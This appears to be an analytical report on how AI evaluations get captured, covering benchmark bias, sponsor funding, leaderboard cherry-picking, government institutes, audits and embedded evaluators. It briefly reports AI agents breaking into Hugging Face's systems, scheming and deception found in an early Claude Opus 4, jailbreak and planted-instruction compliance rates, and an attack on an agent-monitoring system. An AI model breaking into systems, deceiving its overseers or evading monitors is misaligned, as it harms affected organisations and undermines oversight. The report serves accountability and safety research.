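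The size of the advantage depends on what the public can already get. ExploitGym, a test that university researchers published in May, measures whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, while most other models succeeded on fewer than 15. Willison quotes these results in his article on the Hugging Face attack. On that evidence, Mythos was the strongest model, but GPT-5.5 was fairly close. However, the test measured what the models could do under controlled conditions, and GPT-5.5 might refuse the same tasks for an ordinary customer.

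The reported benefits to defenders are encouraging but vague. Anthropic said in June that the models had helped its partners secure critically important software, but its launch post gave no numbers. To judge the programme, outsiders would want to know how many serious flaws the partners had found, how many of those a public model could have found, how many the software's makers had fixed, and how long the repairs took. Anthropic could publish these figures without describing any unfixed flaw.

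OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. After the July attack, it said it was helping Hugging Face's staff use its models to improve their defences, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports the company's view that such models could find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed. OpenAI did not say whether Hugging Face had applied before. If a company as prominent as Hugging Face was not already in the programme, many smaller organisations were probably outside it too.

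People outside these programmes wanted more access, though not all wanted the same thing. Delangue called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and told Fortune that open models were the fastest way to reach defenders beyond the biggest companies. Fable also refused requests from Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, so working for a large company did not guarantee that Fable's classifiers would let a trusted expert's requests through. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, the head of information security at Cequence Security, called it ironic that an American company's refusal left investigators relying on a Chinese model, given where many cyber threats come from.

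Open models are a difficult substitute for some organisations. A reader of Hugging Face's account asked how a small organisation without expensive servers could analyse an attack in the same way. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop machines made for AI. Even if that is right, the organisation would have to buy the machines, set them up and learn to use them before an attack. A company with no security staff is unlikely to have done this or to have joined a programme for trusted defenders.

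Lambert accepts that Anthropic might check who its customers are, but he sees no good reason for it to refuse researchers at universities and nonprofits. His case is strong for the limits on AI development, because hardly any university has enough computing power to build a rival to Claude. But competitors can read the results that researchers publish, and a foreign laboratory could pose as an academic group. Anthropic could reasonably ask researchers for their institution's name and a description of their project, but it would have less excuse for refusing them all.

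Developers have good reasons to start with a small group. Every new member has employees who might misuse the model and accounts that somebody might steal, and partners do not need a jailbreak to misuse Mythos. A programme with 5,000 members will also be harder to supervise than one with 50. These risks justify expanding slowly, but not keeping the criteria vague. A developer could publish its conditions for membership, answer applications by a fixed date and give reasons when it refuses. It could also let somebody outside the company hear appeals, particularly from applicants who compete with it.

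A developer could also prepare for emergencies by checking hospitals, software companies and other likely targets in advance, and giving each of them an account that its staff can activate when they find an intruder. The advance checks are necessary because the developer cannot lift its safeguards for anyone who claims to be under attack, since attackers would make the same claim. The developer would watch each active account closely and close it when the investigation ended. If Hugging Face had held such an account with Anthropic in July, its investigators might have been able to use Claude to read the attack records.

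## How evaluations can be captured

Companies and governments usually defend a release or a restriction by citing an evaluation. The evaluation is less trustworthy if the company being tested, or whoever sponsors the test, can skew how it is designed and run, what the testers can access, or what gets published. This is evaluation capture. It can happen even where nobody has captured the law, because a sensible law can rely on a biased test.

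An evaluation can be captured deliberately, as when somebody deletes a frightening result, or without any bad intent. A team that runs many honest tests and reports only the most striking result will mislead its readers, even if nobody on the team realises that luck produced it. An outside tester who needs a developer's permission to examine its next model may drop an awkward question without anyone asking her to.

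### Where interests can enter

Suppose Heron's developer wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Someone has to make each of the decisions below, and each could push the answer either way.

| Decision | Could make Heron look safer | Could make Heron look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk to test | Test for insults and skip hacking | Test hacking on networks with hardly any defences |
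| Who pays | A sponsor that wants to release Heron | A sponsor that wants limits on models like Heron |
| Access and time | A week with the public version, which refuses most requests | Months with an unrestricted version that nobody can buy |
| Which runs count | Report the success rate of single attempts | Report the best of 100 attempts |
| Who may publish | The developer holds back a bad result | The developer announces a bad result but not the details needed to check it |
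| Where the danger threshold lies | Heron must shut down a hospital unaided | Heron must explain a known attack |
| How to present the result | "We found no significant help to attackers" | "We cannot rule out significant help to attackers" |
| How officials use it | As a reason not to legislate | As a reason to ban a competitor |

If Heron succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 1% figure is a better guide to what a bored teenager could do, and the 63% figure to what a patient criminal could do with an automated script. A developer that publishes only one figure leads readers to worry about one of these people and overlook the other.

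The wording of a result can matter as much. The results of the Massachusetts biology trial were so uncertain that a company could honestly report either "no significant effect" or that the models might more than double a novice's chances on a typical task.

A developer can also change the consequences of crossing a threshold. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There is a decent argument for this, since one company's restraint achieves less if attackers can use a competitor's model. But it also means market pressure can affect how OpenAI responds to a bad evaluation result.

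Developers have a reason to understate danger, because a bad result can delay a product. They sometimes also have a reason to overstate it, because a model that is very good at hacking is an impressive product, and a company can use the same finding to justify restricting its customers or rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, which was both a warning and good advertising. The claim may also have been correct, since Mythos Preview did best on the university researchers' ExploitGym test.

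Officials then have to decide what the evaluation means for policy. Yew and Judge criticise voluntary commitments, including "if-then" promises to add protections if a model shows a certain capability. The developer controls both the test and the promise. Such a commitment could still be better than a bad law, but an official who accepts it relies on the company at every step in the table.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

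A developer can unknowingly choose a flattering test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or mostly give higher scores to more capable models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined these into one ability score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

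They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. A negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | Safe behaviour it is supposed to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
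| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that users have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked ability at least as well as a typical ability test did. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its score on them just by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

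Ren and colleagues' best example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Another is right 90% of the time but always gives its confidence as 99%. That overconfidence could be dangerous if a doctor relied on the model. Yet on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the second model gets about 0.10 and the first gets 0.24, because the score also rewards accuracy. On one language test, they found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

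None of this requires dishonesty. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies want to look responsible, that researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants, and that people assume anything a safety team publishes must be about safety. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison.

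A benchmark that correlates with ability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it was bigger. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, so the exact numbers may have changed. Its main lesson is that the same series of models could seem to get safer every year if the developer reported only ETHICS and TruthfulQA, or more dangerous if it reported only WMDP.

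Dan Hendrycks, the study's last listed author, had an interest in the results because he also helped create ETHICS and WMDP. Its findings were unfavorable to ETHICS but favorable to WMDP, so it would be hard to argue that he was simply protecting his own work.

### Who pays for the questions

FrontierMath is a set of new and very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure what the best models can do. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding secret until the day of the announcement.

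Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems did not know that OpenAI had funded it. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained that nobody had told them even on 20 December. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI would keep back as a check. Epoch AI was still preparing those 50 in January 2025, so it could not yet verify o3's score.

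OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development, and no public evidence contradicts them. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. Its engineers learn which topics to work on, and they can try several versions of a model on the real questions before choosing one. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done either.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. The released version was a different model that used less computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December. But anyone who bought access to o3 because of the 25% score would have been disappointed.

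Epoch AI has a reasonable defence for taking the money. Hundreds of original problems are expensive to produce, and it had approached several other funders first. Without OpenAI, the benchmark might not have existed, and OpenAI's funding did not make the problems easier. The secrecy is much harder to defend. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented the group from disclosing the funding earlier. If the mathematicians had known, some might have refused to contribute or asked for a promise that OpenAI would never see the solutions.

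A sponsor would want its model to score high on FrontierMath, which measures ability, but might want a low score on a test of dangerous biology. If the sponsor could see the biology questions, it could train its model to refuse those particular questions without removing the underlying knowledge.

### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. Developers advertise these scores, and journalists often treat the top model as the best in the world.

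Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. From contests they collected on the site between January and March 2025, they found that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once under false names. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten over the whole period. A company could see the scores of all its variants and publish only one.

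Each variant's score contains some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. The luck averages out to zero for any one variant, but the company picks the variant with the highest score, which is probably one of the luckiest. With 27 variants, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will score more than one standard error (the typical size of the luck) above its true level. If the variants are all equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

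The next table shows how the advantage grows. It uses a standard error of 11 points, roughly what the published ranges for Singh and colleagues' own test models imply.

| Equally good variants tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A model with a 22-point lead wins only about 53% of contests, an advantage few users would notice. The lead can still change the model's rank because so many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them.

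LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose among variants benefits from such noise.

LMArena's other objections are stronger. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 identical models would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The table's method gives the same figure for a standard error of 5 points, and scores based on more votes do have smaller errors. The site also keeps collecting votes after a model's release. If 3,000 votes from the test period are combined with 3,000 later ones, the luck in the original score counts for about half as much.

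Singh and colleagues had claimed a much larger advantage from their own simulation, although their paper is inconsistent about its size. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. If Meta's 27 variants really differed, choosing the best was partly sensible product development, which a good test should help a company do.

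However, the public could not tell how much of the score was luck, because the results for the other variants stayed private. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply did not address this cherry-picking. Readers of the leaderboard also couldn't be sure that the model with the high score was the one they could use. The Llama 4 model that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the version Meta released to the public, it came 32nd.

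Private tests also gave companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all user questions, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. They then trained a model on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. With a 70% share, the model won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% with none. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a company would gain on the real site.

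It is unclear whether Arena meant to favour anyone. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could ask. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own open-weight models and thought the site was neglecting them, so the accusers also had a commercial interest. However, anyone can check much of their evidence against public records.

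After the dispute, LMArena said it would state explicitly that all developers could test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This would reduce the effect of luck but would not reveal how the rejected variants had scored. LMArena's September 2025 policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

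Luck can inflate the top score even if every company submits only one model and follows the rules. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and measured how much the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the winner's score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points.

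On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that 0.9 points of this score was luck, and that the top 13 models were too close for the test to rank reliably. The best score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the records companies announced may therefore have reflected no real improvement.

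Keeping the questions secret does not remove this kind of luck, which can also distort danger scores. If Heron's developer tested 27 equally risky versions and released the one with the lowest danger score, that version would look about two standard errors safer than it was.

### Access, time and permission to publish

Outside testers can avoid some of a company's biases, but they usually need the company to give them access. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, so a tester with only a week might have honestly reported that they did not exist.

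A company can also influence an evaluation if it has to approve what the evaluator publishes. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models complete long tasks, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave it unusually sensitive information, including some about how the company had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to its other published reports. The information improved the evaluation. There is no sign that OpenAI removed a bad result, but readers have to trust that it did not.

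*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that an independent evaluator needs freedom to publish, the means to run and repeat its tests, and enough security to continue when a new model comes out. The paper distinguishes control over the design of a test from control over the computers, data, money and model access it needs. A researcher who relies on free credits from an AI company may be completely free to design her study, but the company can end it by not renewing the credits. She therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if it has never threatened her.

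Adan and colleagues examined 12 evaluation projects about Africa and found that designers who did not control these resources were at most partly independent. They also looked at three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped analyse the results. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. No published document shows the Kenyan institute running a model.

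This doesn't mean the results were wrong, and Kenya may have run tests that nobody recorded. But if Kenyan officials had doubted a result, they might not have been able to repeat the test. The same could be true of almost any small country, university or charity that evaluates frontier models.

### A simulated evaluator for sale

Evaluation capture is hard to study directly because nobody can rerun the AI market with a more independent evaluator. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues instead simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of investor and funder, and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the companies divided their budgets among research, safety and product development. In some runs decisions followed simple rules, and in others language models played the companies, regulator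 and funders.

To simulate capture, Dave and colleagues made the evaluator a business. Companies could pay to submit a model several times in a round and keep the best score. Those that paid also got some information about how new benchmarks would weight different skills. Some had rich parent companies to cover the fees.

The two kinds of run gave different results on who would benefit. Across 30 rule-based runs, capture seemed to concentrate the market in fewer companies, although the effect was weak enough to be chance. In the two runs with language models, the market became less concentrated. The rule-based version had also led Dave and colleagues to hypothesize that capture would move customers toward companies that invested in safety, but the language-model runs did not support this. One company, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting safety's share of its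 budget by about 2 points. It seems to have gained because it was well placed to use the extra submissions.

In both language-model runs, capture slightly widened the gap between the companies' scores and how well their models served customers. This fits the worry about paid evaluators, but the evidence is weak. There were only two runs, and the researchers had programmed the companies to keep the best of several noisy scores, so higher scores were to be expected. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not claim to predict any real market.

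Their main experiment was larger and examined secret test questions, a common defence against cheating. When the simulated evaluator made all its benchmarks private, the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but grew on the other three, including one about clinical reasoning. The private version of that benchmark gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the companies had spent more on, so their scores rose although their models were no more useful to doctors. The researchers had written these differences into the simulation, but a real evaluator could make the same mistake, and outsiders would find it harder to notice if they could not see the questions.

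### Governments as evaluators

A government institute does not sell models, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But the politicians who oversee it have policies to defend and foreign rivals to criticise, and they can change its leaders, budget and instructions.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also cut a passage encouraging them to look for models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth.

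In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later became CAISSI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Critics make a similar accusation against AI companies. The new centre would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would look for security flaws and hidden influence in foreign models. It would also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is an odd task for a body that is supposed to measure impartially.

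These changes mostly affected which questions the government asked. They give no reason to think CAISI would measure hacking skills wrongly, but a government that stops looking for racial discrimination will have less evidence of it. The earlier agreement was a political choice too. Republicans in Congress suspected that research on fairness was a way to make models suppress conservative opinions, and would have seen the new wording as a correction. Britain also narrowed its institute's work in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

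CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, is a good test of whether political instructions spoil the measurements. Two months earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had told the centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and reported that:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks.
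- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

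The measurements cover three models from one Chinese company and none from France or Canada, so they do not establish Lutnick's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The planted-instruction test is useful to any business choosing a model for an agent, whatever its view of China. The jailbreak result is useful to a company that wants to offer DeepSeek to the public, but less useful for judging what a skilled attacker could do, since anyone can also strip the refusals from an American open-weight model.

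The result on government narratives is probably accurate, because Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the official line. But the test covered only the Chinese government's narratives, so a model that repeated false claims from the US government could have got a perfect score.

CAISI has a good case for doing this work. Chinese developers publish few comparable safety tests, and American businesses were already using their models. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, independent researchers can repeat many of the tests. CAISI also found serious problems in American products, which suggests that it doesn't exist only to praise American AI. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine them to take control of the systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws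 within one business day.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is also mildly reassuring. K3's weak hacking results made American companies look good, but they undermined the idea that the model was an emergency. That same month, senior American officials were threatening its developer with sanctions. Britain's institute shared the work, so American officials would have had trouble quietly changing the result.

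The government's silence is more worrying than the numbers it has published. One careful page of analysis could have shown whether the Fable 5 order was based on the centre's evidence. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so the public cannot tell its measurements apart from what politicians say about them.

CAISI also depends on the companies for early access to closed models. If it embarrassed one of them too often, that company could stop cooperating. A government evaluator can therefore face pressure from both the White House and the companies it tests, which will sometimes want different results.

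### Results that hurt the sponsor

Dependence does not always corrupt evaluations, since companies often publish bad news about their own models. The safety report that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside group Anthropic had invited to test an early version, had found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic said it had since fixed the underlying problem, and it released a later version.

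In the clearest example from 2026, OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a company test, and it tightened its controls afterward even though this hampered its research somewhat. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills, giving up ordinary customers who would have paid for it.

These cases show that company tests can find serious dangers and that the findings can change a company's decisions. An admission against a company's interest is more credible than a boast, since the company has less reason to invent it. But each company had other reasons to disclose what it did. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was investigating it, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret. Anthropic could present the Mythos decision as proof of its caution and its technical lead. It also released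 Opus 4 after making changes that Apollo had not approved.

Companies choose which bad results to publish, so if one discloses three alarming results, outsiders can't tell whether it found three or thirty. Google DeepMind allegedly blocked a paper unflattering to Gemini, which suggests that some results go unpublished. The number of bad results a company discloses is therefore a poor measure of its honesty. It would be more useful to know which tests the company had planned and whether it published all the results.

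A reassuring result can also be believable if the researchers chose their main measure in advance. The researchers in the partly industry-funded biology trial had registered theirs, so they could not have searched through 27 outcomes for the one the sponsors would like best.

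## Arrangements meant to keep evaluations independent

An evaluator may depend on the company she is testing for access to its models, a promise not to sue her, her fee and permission to publish. Most proposals for making evaluators independent deal with only one or two of these, and some make her depend on somebody else instead.

### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Anyone who tries to break a model's safeguards is probably violating its terms of service, even if she plans to report every flaw to the developer. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who do this risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked leading developers to promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, or suspend their accounts. Because a researcher's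 prompts can look exactly like an attacker's, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that researchers should be able to appeal suspensions.

The idea of a legal safe harbour for evaluators comes from computer security, where many software companies promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, supports safe harbours for AI evaluators.

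The weak point is the definition of good faith. If the company decides who qualifies, it can protect friendly researchers and leave out its critics, or write the disclosure rules so that publishing an embarrassing result breaks them. If the definition is too loose, an attacker can claim to be a researcher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting only people who follow established best practices, which works if someone other than the developers writes those practices.

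A safe harbour also covers only the testing that an outsider can already do. It would protect a student who tested Fable 5's classifiers, but it would not give her access to an unreleased model or to a company's records of what its own AI agents had done.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see that kind of private information, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust the result. Lead author Miles Brundage used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

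At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

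An audit at any level available today could therefore miss deception by a determined company. A developer could advertise an "AAL-1 audit" to customers who don't know that it is the lowest grade. Audits also go out of date. If an auditor approves Heron in March and its developer retrains it in April, the company should not cite the March audit in June. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true.

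Evaluators sometimes need to keep their test questions secret from the company being tested, as OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath questions shows. MINT Research describes newer methods that hide the questions, and quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers think this will matter most for tests of hacking and tests by governments. Hiding the questions prevents a developer from training on them, but it doesn't stop the developer from suppressing the results if the evaluator's contract allows it.

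### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, where no outside tester was watching them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests, in which outsiders query a model before its release, reveal little about how a company monitors and restricts its own agents. It recommends embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work at the company with much the same access as its employees. In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

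On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies had been running a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The rule is sensible because a harsh report could cost Accenture far more in lost consulting work than it earned from the evaluation. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

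Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of these evaluations. They cite Aditya Soni's 13 October Reuters article, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Soni that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". One of Soni's sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Soni also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

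OpenAI told Reuters that it was only redacting confidential information from reports, not seeking approval over their full text. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. These replies are compatible with much of what the anonymous sources said, because the evidence for a finding about risk can also be a trade secret. The article and the paper that cites it are not fully independent, since Soni quotes Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors. But the contract and the companies' replies are enough to show that the disagreement was real.

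Two days after the article, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's most generous arrangement with OpenAI's best-documented one. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

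| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Free conversation only with staff OpenAI has approved |
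| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The company says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

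OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

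The most worrying term at OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be wrong or have a grudge, and Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But employees often know about problems that nobody wrote down, and they may now be afraid to mention them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but the story will probably make employees more wary of answering Apollo's questions even if OpenAI is right.

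There is some evidence that a company will tolerate criticism from evaluators with inside access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey. Five months later, the company gave METR more access. METR also handled redactions well in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on four developers, by stating that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

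METR's experience at OpenAI is less reassuring. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, grew from a planned two days on site to six, and the investigators received more complete records only on the last visit. According to Reuters, the two groups changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and editing. A right to publish cannot solve this problem, because developers could still choose not to invite evaluators the next time.

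UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot remove its examiners. Even examiners with legal powers can become too friendly with the people they watch. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His report described a culture of deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen capture begin within three weeks.

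With a legal right of access, evaluators would at least not need a company's invitation. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers such a right to data from the largest online platforms, if they can show that they need it. A platform that objects can offer different data. Kalkar and colleagues would adapt this for AI by letting an outside arbitrator settle disputes. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was too limited for a conclusion, so that a company could not pass an evaluation by withholding information.

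### What client payment did to auditors

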